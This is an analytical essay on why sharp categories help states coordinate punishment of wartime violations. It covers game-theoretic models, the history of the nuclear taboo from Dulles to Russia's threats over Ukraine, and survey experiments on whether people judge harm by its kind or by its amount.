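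The published figure doesn't have to be accurate. If the rule is to punish when a named UN office reports a share above 1%, a report of 1.01% is as clear a trigger as one of 5%. Even if France has intelligence suggesting that the true share is 0.8%, it will follow the report as long as it expects the United States to do so and cares mainly about acting together. Morris and Shin describe a similar effect in financial markets, which can react strongly when a central banker merely states the obvious, because traders learn what other traders have heard.

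A shared measurement turns a threshold into something like a category, because the office either has reported more than 1% or has not. This seriously limits the argument for categorical concepts, since a measured threshold offers the same certainty while staying closer to the harm that people care about.

States would first have to agree on which figure counts, since one of the UN's two figures for Syria was above 1% and the other was below it. Both figures also came out only in the year after the period they covered. Once a war is under way, the offender has a reason to keep the UN office's investigators out, and its allies have a reason to challenge the office's methods.

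States can also coordinate by telling each other what they intend to do. In the game with p at 2/3, neither state has a reason to mislead the other, since both do equally well in either stable outcome. France could telephone Washington and say that it intends to punish. Hoffman and colleagues assume that the two decide without discussion, and suggest that conflicts of interest may hinder discussion. That is plausible when one state trades heavily with the offender and would welcome an excuse to do nothing, because it may then report a suspiciously low estimate. The theorem applies best to states that need each other's help but don't fully trust each other's reports, and has little force among close allies who trust each other's intelligence.

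### Does the theorem explain real norms?

Hoffman and colleagues apply their result to cases outside war. Companies that want to keep prices high may find it easier to enforce "sell only through De Beers", the diamond company, than "charge at least 20% more than your costs", because they can't see each other's costs exactly. They also note that the Boston Tea Party followed a new tax on tea, although other cuts had lowered the overall tax rate. They suggest that people who must act together to revolt respond more readily to a new kind of tax than to a higher rate.

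These cases fit the theorem, but the researchers picked them with the theorem in mind, and each has other explanations. For example, colonists who objected to Parliament taxing them at all would have objected even to a tiny tax.

Categories are also easier to notice, describe and remember than amounts, and that alone might explain their popularity. Hoffman and colleagues agree that this plays a part, but argue that it cannot explain why categories persist when the stakes are high and officials deliberate carefully, as they did over the use of gas at Iwo Jima and in Syria. But careful officials might also favour a category because it is the conspicuous place to stop, which is Schelling's explanation and doesn't depend on anyone having a noisy estimate.

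The theorem's distinctive prediction is that people should rely on categories more when they have to enforce a norm together than when each can act alone. People choosing whom to date, for example, consider height and income by degrees, and nobody else has to agree with their choice. Yoeli and colleagues have also run experiments on judgement and punishment.

The theorem compares a category with a threshold, so it does not rule out a penalty that grows smoothly with the harm, such as Schelling's small penalty for each step. Hoffman and colleagues extend the model to penalties of varying size and report that thresholds still fail except with special payoffs, but a smooth penalty has no threshold. Two governments with estimates of 1.0% and 1.1% would impose slightly different sanctions, and if a small mismatch matters little to them, neither has much reason to deviate. Smooth penalties are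 more likely to fail when sanctions are all-or-nothing, such as going to war.

### Coarse reports and too many lines

If states had only rough grades to go on, more thresholds would become stable, but *Coordination on a Grid* (Hou, 2026) shows that this creates a different difficulty. Hou studies two players in a global game whose information comes in discrete levels, such as credit ratings, inspection grades or rounded scores. They can then receive exactly the same report, which almost never happens on a smooth scale. The probability of this, κ (kappa), determines how many thresholds the players could sustain.

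Suppose the same two investors now receive reports of θ in steps of 0.1. Each report is equally likely to be correct, one step too high or one step too low, so the chance that both get the same report is 1/3. If both use 0.7 as their cut-off, neither has a reason to depart from it. An investor whose report is 0.7 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other's is at least 0.7, so she expects to gain about 0.37 from investing and invests. An investor whose report is 0.6 puts that chance at 1/3 and would expect to lose about 0.07 by investing, so she stays out.

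The same is true if they both use 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. On a smooth scale only 1/2 would have survived. In general, where b is the extra payoff from acting together and Δ (delta) is the size of a step, Hou proves that the self-sustaining cut-offs fill an interval of width

Δ + bκ.

The table applies this formula to the investors, for whom b is 1.

| Size of a step | Largest error | Chance of identical reports | Self-sustaining cut-offs |
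|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/9 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1/21 | 0.48 to 0.53 |

The first two rows show that more accurate measurement can make the outcome harder to predict. When errors are smaller but the steps stay the same size, the investors get identical reports more often, and more cut-offs become stable. The last row shows that finer steps have the opposite effect. Hou therefore recommends that anyone who makes such reports more accurate also make the scale finer, if they want less doubt about where people will act.

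Hou also reinterprets an odd feature of global games. On a smooth scale, only one cut-off is stable however small the errors are, but every cut-off from 0 to 1 is stable if there are no errors. With reports in steps, the change can be gradual. If the errors shrink faster than the steps, the players nearly always get the same report, and the range of stable cut-offs widens towards 0 to 1. If the steps shrink faster, the range narrows to a single cut-off.

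Hoffman and colleagues find that states cannot sustain a threshold, while Hou finds that players can sustain too many. Both results depend on how likely two observers are to get the same reading. For the grades from 1 to 10, this probability was 1/(2k + 1), and the range of p that sustained the rule was exactly that wide. On a smooth scale the probability is zero. Hou's game then has a single cut-off, because the payoffs depend on θ and fix where the cut-off lies. In Hoffman and colleagues' game nothing fixes the threshold's position, so no threshold survives.

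Hou's problem also arises in the punishment game when the scale is coarse. If grades can be off by one step and p is 0.6, France and the United States could punish from grade 4, 6 or 8 upwards. Each rule is stable if both states follow it, and the model doesn't determine which one they will follow. If France punishes from grade 4 and the United States from grade 8, France will punish alone. The same problem arises with a single published death toll, because the states could draw the line at 1%, 2% or 5%.

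Hou treats having several stable lines as a risk, but it could also let states choose the line that would prevent the most harm. To choose the same line, they would need a focal point or an explicit agreement, and a number on a scale of ten similar grades may not stand out enough to be a focal point.

A yes-or-no test spares states the choice of where to draw the line, since the only place for it is between yes and no. This helps only while states agree on what the test covers. A government that wants to ban chemical weapons still has to decide whether tear gas counts, and two governments that decide differently can each have a sharp rule and still fail to act together.

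## The nuclear taboo: a convention that all nuclear weapons are different

The line between nuclear and other weapons has held longer than most limits in war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The line may explain this restraint, but states may have held back for other reasons.

Suppose a government is losing a war against a country without nuclear weapons, and a general proposes a small nuclear strike on enemy troops. The cabinet may refuse because it fears that the enemy's nuclear-armed ally would strike back, which is deterrence. It may refuse out of a habit of restraint, if its forces have planned and trained for other weapons for decades. It may be keeping to a convention, a rule that each state follows because it expects others to follow it. Or it may be observing a taboo, a prohibition that people refuse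 to weigh against the benefits of breaking it.

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) distinguishes the nuclear taboo, which is the belief that states ought not to use nuclear weapons, from non-use itself. States can leave their weapons unused without any taboo, and a leader who doesn't share the belief may still feel bound by it because voters and allies hold it.

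The argument that sharp categories help actors coordinate requires only a convention that all nuclear weapons are different. A taboo would also help with commitment, because people who refuse to weigh costs and benefits at all are hard to talk into a small exception.

### Why small weapons get no exemption

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that by the end of Eisenhower's presidency in 1961, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional explosives. If people objected only to the scale of destruction, they should have exempted these small weapons. Some military planners thought the small weapons should be exempt, but "size was no excuse", and the taboo covered them too.

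Schelling asked what would have been so terrible about using three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Indochina, in 1954. He asked the same about using a nuclear depth charge against submarines far out at sea. Some people answered that nuclear weapons were obviously different, and that anyone who had to ask would not understand. Others made arguments about slippery slopes and clear boundaries, sometimes comparing a small bomb to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic.

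The second answer applies his older reasoning about gas, that under a complete ban neither side has to guess how much is allowed. A ban on all nuclear weapons also fits the yes-or-no test in Hoffman and colleagues' model. Other governments might disagree about the size of an explosion, but they could usually tell from radioactive debris whether it was nuclear.

Schelling thought the line was a convention, something that arises as if by agreement. He saw the same all-or-nothing quality in other wartime limits. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, and Chinese aircraft based there touched down briefly in North Korea on the way to their targets. The stop let both sides treat the raids as coming from North Korea.

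### The campaign against a "false distinction"

The American government spent much of the 1950s trying to end the convention that nuclear weapons are different. In February 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he told the council that they had to find some way to remove the taboo. Later that month, Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

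As Tannenwald recounts, the administration had practical reasons for this. Small nuclear weapons seemed cheaper than large armies, and threats to use them would be more believable if people regarded them as ordinary. The armed forces wrote them into their plans, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy of using them first if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces. Dulles argued in public that atomic weapons merely had "greater destructive capacities" than earlier ones. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

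Dulles may also have looked for a convenient first case. Schelling cites McGeorge Bundy's history of nuclear decisions, which suggests that Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff hoped to use Dien Bien Phu to make atomic bombs acceptable internationally. Schelling thought Dulles might have seen another opportunity at Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island near the Chinese coast. If China had invaded, a nuclear strike on its fleet would have killed soldiers at sea and few if any civilians. People who want to keep a line may therefore resist even a mild breach, because it is the easiest to excuse and could make the next one easier.

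China did not invade, and the campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars. A year later Eisenhower told him that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed the administration's nuclear strategy.

Lyndon Johnson took the opposite position in September 1964. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said, and using one after "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling, struck by the number, understood Johnson to mean that those years were an investment that a single use could destroy.

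Soviet leaders also seem to have relied on the line between nuclear and conventional weapons while denying that they did. Throughout the 1960s they officially maintained that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. Schelling called this arms control, as real as if the two sides had signed a treaty. But the spending doesn't show that Soviet leaders felt moral revulsion at nuclear weapons, since, as Tannenwald notes, they wanted to avoid starting an exchange that could devastate their own country.

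### Neutron bombs and nuclear canals

Later disputes concerned nuclear devices that would do less harm than usual, or none. The neutron bomb was a small weapon designed to kill with radiation while causing less damage from blast and heat. When Jimmy Carter's administration considered building it in the late 1970s, critics warned that its limited destructiveness would tempt commanders to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, weakening what strategists called the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. Schelling considered the argument valid, "whether or not it deserved to be decisive". Carter shelved the bomb, though Tannenwald observes that it was hardly more inhumane than the huge warheads already in the American arsenal.

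The nuclear taboo extended to peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers proposed using them to dig harbours, new river beds in northern Russia and a canal to divert water from the Nile. According to Schelling, the decisive objection was that such projects would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. He also recalled a 1970s plan to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. Arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it unanimously, without feeling any need to argue.

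These cases suggest that people cared about whether an explosion was nuclear as well as how much damage it did, because they rejected explosions that were meant to hurt nobody. But there were other objections. Tannenwald reports that the United States ended its peaceful explosions programme in 1974 partly because of doubts about feasibility and concerns about environmental damage. Officials also worried about making nuclear technology more appealing to other countries.

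### How people came to see the line

In 1945, few people treated the physical difference between nuclear and chemical explosives as a moral or political boundary. The firebombing of Tokyo that March killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000. Many American leaders saw Hiroshima as a continuation of the firebombing, and about 86% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings soon after the war.

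Tannenwald argues that governments could have treated the atomic bomb either as a larger version of the bombs that had already destroyed cities or like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but largely not in the Second. American authorities were worried enough about the comparison with gas to play down evidence of radiation sickness.

Several developments favoured the second precedent. Harry Truman kept the bombs out of military custody and reserved the decision to use them for the president. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons of any size, along with lethal chemical and biological weapons. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, a worldwide protest movement publicised the dangers of fallout. People began to think of nuclear weapons as a kind of poison as well as an explosive, which gave them a reason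 to treat even small ones as different from conventional weapons.

Tannenwald identifies four ways the taboo grew. Protesters and non-nuclear states put pressure on governments. The Soviet Union denounced nuclear weapons, partly because the United States depended on them more. Leaders such as Truman found the weapons abhorrent. Each crisis that passed without their use made non-use more normal. The process also depended on luck. She suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

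She uses this history to criticise accounts that treat the line as a ready-made focal point. Schelling also thought that what people find conspicuous depends on who they are and what they have experienced, so his account is compatible with hers. But her history is a reason to doubt that expectations always form easily around differences in kind. Governments in 1945 could see that the bomb was different without expecting everyone to act on the difference, like the students who noticed that Shanghai was the only city but chose a president anyway.

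### Explanations that do without a taboo

Deterrence, the best-known alternative explanation, accounts for why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both could retaliate. It less easily explains why nuclear states did not use their nuclear weapons in wars against countries that had none. Tannenwald (1999) lists several such cases in *The Nuclear Taboo*, including the United States in Vietnam, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. She also notes that the United States had either a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming advantage for about ten years after 1945.

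Nuclear weapons may also have been of little military use in some of these wars. In Korea, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that they had too few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe. They also saw few suitable targets, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other generals disagreed about the targets. The air force's chief of staff tested the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River, barely scarred it, and reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy it.

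The records from Korea also contain a categorical objection to using atomic bombs. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that even if atomic bombs achieved the same military results as conventional ones, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". The official objected to the means rather than the amount of destruction. But the warning was about consequences, so it doesn't show that the official thought atomic bombing wrong in itself.

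In *Taboo or tradition* (Paul, 2010), T. V. Paul argues that states deter themselves from using nuclear weapons because people know how horrific the effects are, so any state that used them would damage its reputation, and that this restraint has created a tradition of non-use. He thinks "taboo" is too strong a word, because taboos forbid people even to discuss breaking them, whereas nuclear states have detailed plans for nuclear war and have considered it in many crises. He thinks the tradition only partly explains non-use, and that states could abandon it if their circumstances changed.

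Tannenwald responds to such objections by arguing that prohibitions develop gradually. Over time the taboo has ruled out uses that governments once considered reasonable, leaving little beyond use as a last resort. Nuclear arsenals still exist, which shows that the taboo is not fully robust, but in her view this doesn't mean there is no taboo.

Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, think that both sides of this debate have lumped different explanations together. Deterrence can work through the harm retaliation would do or through its credibility, which is how likely an enemy thinks retaliation is. Moral restraint can come from a taboo on nuclear weapons as such or from non-combatant immunity, the rule that armies should spare civilians. Their fifth explanation is contestation, in which people argue over which of several conflicting norms applies.

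The differences matter most for precise, low-yield weapons. The table summarises what Goddard and Larkin expect under each explanation if states acquire more of these weapons.

| What restrains states | Expected effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| The cost of retaliation | Use may become more likely, because strikes and retaliation would do less damage |
| The credibility of threats | Use may become less likely, because enemies would find the threats easier to believe |
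| A taboo on all nuclear weapons | No change |
| Non-combatant immunity | Use may become more likely, because strikes would kill fewer civilians |
| Argument over which norm applies | Either, depending on who persuades more people |

### Why non-use cannot settle the question

All of these explanations predict that nuclear use will be rare, so another year without it is only weak evidence for one over the others. Suppose the chance of non-use in any one crisis is 95% under a true taboo and 90% under Paul's tradition. Ten independent crises in a row without nuclear use would then be only 1.7 times as likely under the taboo as under the tradition. Real crises are not independent, since each one that passes without nuclear use strengthens the precedent for the next. The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided fighting each other directly during the Cold War, so there were few chances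 to see what would have stopped them from using nuclear weapons.

Records of private deliberation are more useful. In her 1999 article, Tannenwald looks for officials who mention a taboo as an obstacle or who call nuclear use simply wrong. If only material factors mattered, she would expect them to discuss targets, stockpiles and escalation instead. People can invoke morality to justify decisions they made for other reasons, but Dulles had no such motive, because he was complaining that the taboo prevented something he wanted to be free to do.

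Dulles's complaints are good evidence that people treated nuclear weapons as a separate category, but they don't settle the dispute with Paul. Dulles regarded the taboo as a belief held by others that would hurt the United States if it used nuclear weapons, which is close to what Paul means by reputation. Tannenwald's stronger evidence comes from officials who personally objected to using them. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded American forces in Korea, later wrote that using nuclear weapons would be "the ultimate in immorality", except in retaliation or to ensure national survival.

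The strongest form of taboo, in which nobody even thinks of using nuclear weapons, would be especially hard to document because nobody would write down a reason for rejecting them. Schelling believed that using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan never occurred to Soviet leaders. But a government that saw no military use for the weapons there might have left equally little evidence.

States' response to a breach would be better evidence of whether they hold a taboo or merely follow a precedent. One use might lead others to abandon a precedent, whereas a taboo could survive and even grow stronger as people recoiled. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo could survive some violations but is more fragile than the taboo on incest, because nuclear use would be highly public and there are too few states for the damage to the taboo to stay contained. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear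 Weapons Taboo*, compare the nuclear taboo with the norm against strategic bombing (air attacks on an enemy's cities and industry), which collapsed in the twentieth century. They conclude that nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts believe.

The choice between "taboo" and "tradition" matters less for the coordination argument, because both Tannenwald and Paul think that states expect others' reactions to harm them if they use nuclear weapons. Dulles's failure suggests that a government could not avoid that harm by choosing a smaller bomb. The evidence is weaker on how often this expectation changed a decision, since officials nearly always had military reasons for restraint as well.

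### A nuclear weapon that would save lives

The convention is hardest to defend when a nuclear strike would kill fewer people than a permitted conventional attack. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American nuclear strike on China's long-range missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used older warheads, each as powerful as 300,000 tons of TNT, but perhaps as few as 700 if it used precise, low-yield ones. Both figures assume that the weapons explode in the air, which reduces fallout. The death tolls of these two nuclear attacks could therefore differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

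Suppose an army wants to destroy a command post. A low-yield nuclear weapon would kill 700 people, and a lawful conventional bombardment that achieved the same result would kill 5,000. If the army keeps to the convention, 4,300 more people die, because the convention rules out nuclear weapons regardless of how many people each attack would kill.

In return, the convention may prevent later nuclear attacks. Let *q* be the amount by which this strike would raise the probability of a later nuclear attack, and let *L* be the number of people that attack would kill. Counting only deaths, the convention is worth keeping here if

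*q* × *L* > 4,300.

If the later attack would kill 100,000 people, *q* has to be more than 4.3 percentage points to justify keeping the convention. If it would kill four million, about 0.11 of a percentage point is enough. If ten such cases arose, keeping the convention would lead to 43,000 deaths, and breaking it would have to raise the probability of the larger attack by about 1.1 percentage points to justify keeping it.

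Nobody knows what *q* is. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, and answered that we do not know. Their use might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or shown that the weapons were effective and acceptable against military targets.

A government at war is also badly placed to do this calculation. The 4,300 lives are immediate and may include its own citizens, while the danger of a later attack is remote and falls partly on others. The government may also underestimate the deaths its own weapon would cause. Dulles was already claiming in 1957 that new designs could confine the damage to chosen targets. When American planners took an interest in nuclear "bunker busters" after 2001, critics replied that the warheads could not go deep enough to avoid spreading radiation for miles. If each government may cross the line whenever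 it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, the line will give little protection. This is a reason to want a taboo, which would stop leaders from reopening the question each time.

Another option would be to draw a new line around precise, low-yield weapons and permit only those. Goddard and Larkin think this could happen if advocates persuade enough people that such weapons respect civilian immunity. But precision and yield are matters of degree. The American B61-12 bomb has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, so the same bomb could fall on either side of the line. An enemy watching an aircraft approach could not tell which setting its crew had chosen.

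Some opponents of nuclear weapons may have made this move easier. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which helped bring about a 2017 treaty banning them, condemns them as uniquely destructive and indiscriminate. Goddard and Larkin point out that this lets advocates of precision reply that their weapons are different. When American Catholic bishops attacked nuclear deterrence as a threat of mass slaughter in the 1980s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered with a moral case for more precise weapons. Schelling's defence of the line doesn't have this weakness, because it rests on the bad precedent that even a harmless nuclear explosion would set, not on every nuclear weapon being terrible. But it may be harder to inspire a protest movement with that argument.

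The taboo has drawbacks even when nobody is tempted to break it. Tannenwald argues in her 1999 article that it may shield other weapons from criticism by directing blame at nuclear ones. The United States dropped conventional explosives on Vietnam equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. In her later article, she adds that terrorists may want radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives, because using them would break a taboo. Such weapons might kill no more people than a conventional bomb, but they would cause more alarm.

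### Russian threats and the state of the taboo

States have tended to value the line between nuclear and conventional weapons more when their conventional forces were strong. In the 1950s the United States feared the larger Soviet army and wanted freedom to use nuclear weapons, while Soviet diplomats campaigned to ban them. After the Cold War the positions changed. Tannenwald notes that a strong taboo would now serve American interests because American conventional forces are superior. Russia dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first in 1993, when its army was weak, and in 2000 it announced that it might use them in response to a conventional attack.

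Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has relied on nuclear threats to discourage the United States and European countries from supporting Ukraine. In March 2024, Vladimir Putin warned that Russia was ready to use nuclear weapons if its existence, sovereignty or independence was at stake.

These threats do not breach the convention, and may get some of their force from it. A threat to use one small nuclear weapon alarms governments more than a threat of equally destructive shelling, because they expect the nuclear weapon to change the whole war. But Tannenwald warned in 2005 that the taboo could weaken if nuclear states relied on such threats. Governments that hear them often enough may come to regard nuclear use as a normal risk of war.

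Russian nuclear restraint in Ukraine would be as hard to interpret as earlier cases, because deterrence and the convention both predict it. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but some of its supporters do, and Russia also has reason to worry about its reputation with countries that have not joined those supporters.

In March 2025, *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) described a nuclear order in upheaval. The United States, Russia and China were investing in more precise, lower-yield weapons, and Goddard thought it unlikely that the United States and Russia would renew New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. She said "nobody knows" how these changes would affect the future of non-use.

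## Experiments on whether people judge by kind or by amount of harm

Cases such as nuclear non-use have too many possible causes to show whether people react to the kind of act or to the amount of harm, but experimenters can vary one and hold the other fixed. Someone who judged purely by amount would think ten executions far worse than one, while someone who judged purely by kind would think them equally bad, and both much worse than none.

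### One execution or ten

Yoeli and colleagues recruited 501 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Each read five stories. In one, a foreign government faces peaceful protests over suspected election fraud and executes unarmed protest leaders, and its allies consider sanctions. Each participant read a version with one randomly chosen number of executions, between one and ten. A control group instead read about unsubstantiated rumours of executions.

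The researchers estimated how much answers changed from the control group to the smallest breach, and with each further level of harm. The table gives some of the results.

| Story and range of harm | Question | Jump from control to smallest breach | Change per further level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 protesters executed | How morally wrong was it? | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 10 protesters executed | Should allies denounce it publicly? | 1.48 | 0.01 |
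| Attack on an island of 1,000 to 10,000 people | How wrong was it? | 1.42 | 0.00 |
| Attack on an island of 1,000 to 10,000 people | Should the owner defend the island? | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| Theft of an item worth $2 to $20 | How morally wrong was it? | 2.28 | 0.03 |
| Theft of an item worth $2 to $20 | How many hours of community service? | 1.01 | 0.00 |

Yoeli and colleagues do not state the units, which are probably standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. The comparison between the last two columns doesn't depend on the units. Nearly all of the reaction to the executions came with the first death.

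The results for the island story were more mixed. Participants thought the attack equally wrong however many people lived there, but they were more willing to see the owner fight for a larger population. A change of 0.04 per level adds up to 0.36 over nine levels, about a third of the initial jump. Perhaps people blame by kind but pay more attention to amounts when the response has serious downsides, as it did in this story, which said that defending the island would lead to many deaths.

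Participants also expected the government to be more likely to kill protesters again if its allies did not respond to the executions, and they were much less willing to support an ally that wanted to do nothing. The number of executions had no detectable effect on either answer. These questions are the most relevant to the coordination argument because they concern how one country's response looks to others.

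People may have rated one execution at the top of the moral wrongness scale, leaving no room for ten to look worse. That would not explain their answers about community service, which could range from 0 to 200 hours. It also would not easily explain the answers to another story, in which a man lets a trolley kill a repairman to save his own car. Participants could choose a prison sentence of up to 100 years, and their answers were almost the same whether the victim had one year or ten years left to live.

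The range of harm tested is a more serious limitation. No experiment compared one execution with a thousand, so the results do not show that people would ignore a difference that large. Each participant also saw only one number, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### Punishing others and protecting oneself

People might be insensitive to amounts only because they find numbers hard to judge. To test this, Yoeli and colleagues had another 578 people play a game for small sums of money, and compared how they punished unfairness to someone else with how they protected themselves from unfairness.

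In the game, one player chose which of two dice to roll. The fair die had three sides that cost the player money and three that cost a partner money. The unfair die had five sides that cost the partner money. The partner could lose either 25 or 50 cents of a 50-cent bonus.

Some participants were outsiders who could pay up to 15 cents to punish the player, who lost three cents for each cent paid. Others were partners who could pay up to 30 cents to leave the game before the roll. With the unfair die, a partner's expected loss was about 21 cents at the lower stake and 42 cents at the higher one.

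Doubling the stake raised what partners would pay to leave more than it raised what outsiders would pay to punish, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.025). Outsiders did respond to unfairness, punishing players who chose the unfair die more than those who chose the fair one, by 0.26. So people could take amounts into account when their own money was at risk, but relied on them less when punishing.

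This fits the theory that people learn to punish by kind because punishers usually need each other's support. Each outsider in the game could punish alone, so the game tests whether people keep the habit in a setting where it serves no purpose.

Another, simpler explanation is that the player chose the die but the experimenters set the stake. An outsider who wanted to punish bad intentions therefore had little reason to punish more when the stake was higher, while a partner deciding whether to leave had good reason to consider the stake, whoever had set it.

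The researchers also tested whether the gap between punishers and partners was larger for the stake than for unfairness. They detected no difference (0.07, p = 0.825), but had expected their sample to be too small for this comparison. The game therefore gives some support to the theory, but less than the stories seem to.

### Nuclear strikes that save soldiers

Surveys about weapons test whether people will support crossing a line they already recognise when doing so brings a benefit. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about using nuclear weapons against an important target. Support rose sharply when a nuclear strike was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. They concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons is weak and does not resemble a taboo.

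Their respondents' reasons support the coordination argument more than this conclusion suggests. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear that it might set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That is close to Schelling's defence of the line. They were weighing consequences, so they did not hold a taboo, but one of those consequences was damage to a convention.

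*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) described an imaginary war with Iran that resembled the American position against Japan in 1945. The United States could end the war with a nuclear strike on a city or lose 20,000 soldiers in a ground campaign. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience that 60% of the public supported a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Support was still almost 60% when the strike would kill two million.

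These answers fit neither theory. People who judged purely by kind would not have approved of nuclear use to save soldiers, and people who judged purely by amount should have objected more to killing two million civilians than to killing 100,000.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave the same scenario to 2,957 American adults in 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk as well as the number of civilians. Respondents chose between continuing a ground war that the United States would eventually win and ending it with a nuclear strike.

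When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8% of respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. That share rose to 50% when the ground war would kill 40,000 Americans. For a strike that would kill two million civilians, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. When 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike.

Across the different levels of American losses, 31.6% supported the smaller strike and 27.6% supported the larger one, which would kill twenty times as many civilians. Slovic and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to psychic numbing, a loss of emotional sensitivity as the number of victims grows.

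Support in this survey was lower than in Sagan's, even when twice as many soldiers were at risk. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, since a person can approve of a strike without preferring it to the alternative. The samples and dates also differ.

The Iran scenario cannot isolate people's attitude to nuclear weapons, because the choice between a ground war and a nuclear strike is also a choice between the lives of American soldiers and those of Iranian civilians. A respondent who rejected the strike might have objected just as strongly to killing 100,000 civilians with ordinary bombs.

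### Weapon type with casualties held constant

To separate these motives, Allison, Herzog and Sukin ran a conjoint experiment in *Too brutal for war* (2026), which varies several features of an option independently to estimate the effect of each. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. The strikes varied in the type of weapon (six types), the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent rated twenty strikes, shown in pairs, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval).

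On average, changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear lowered approval by 0.91 points. Chemical weapons lowered it by 0.73, biological weapons by 0.76, and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, by 0.24. Raising the casualties from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57, and raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased it by 0.18.

Changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear had a larger effect than any change in casualties, although Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence. Casualties do come first in respondents' own accounts of their decisions, with about 71% saying casualties had been very important and 58% saying the type of weapon had been very influential.

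The researchers also estimated how the effect of casualties depends on the weapon. The table shows the average approval predicted from those estimates for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success.

| Weapon | "Some" deaths | "Many" deaths | "A massive amount" of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Cluster | 2.67 | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Chemical | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
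| Nuclear | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.48 |

Respondents approved less of a nuclear strike that would kill "some" people than of a conventional one that would kill "a massive amount". The number of deaths also affected approval less when the weapon was nuclear. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points, but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. The scale may explain part of this difference, because nuclear strikes already rated near the bottom and could not fall much further.

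The vague casualty levels create another problem. Respondents may have imagined more deaths from a nuclear strike that killed "many" people than from a conventional strike described the same way. Some of the apparent aversion to nuclear weapons could therefore be an aversion to the higher death toll they imagined.

Fear of retaliation seems to explain less. Respondents thought China was about as likely to launch a major counterattack after a conventional strike (87.1%) as after a chemical one (87.6%), and slightly less likely to do so after a nuclear strike than after a biological one. But Allison and colleagues asked only whether China would respond, and respondents may have expected a worse response to a nuclear strike.

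The result for cluster munitions suggests that a sharp legal category is not enough to create strong disapproval. Most countries, but not the United States, have banned these weapons, yet respondents treated them much more like conventional weapons than like chemical ones.

### Nuclear against chemical, and hidden support

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether the taboo against chemical weapons or the one against nuclear weapons is stronger. *The lesser evil?*, a 2023 study by Michal Smetana and colleagues, found that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Allison and colleagues found the reverse, though the gap was small. They mention that people may associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states, which their own scenario did not encourage.

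How people rank the two weapons matters little to the argument from coordination if they regard both as over the line. The ranking matters more when a government is choosing between them, or when other governments must decide how severe a penalty each deserves.

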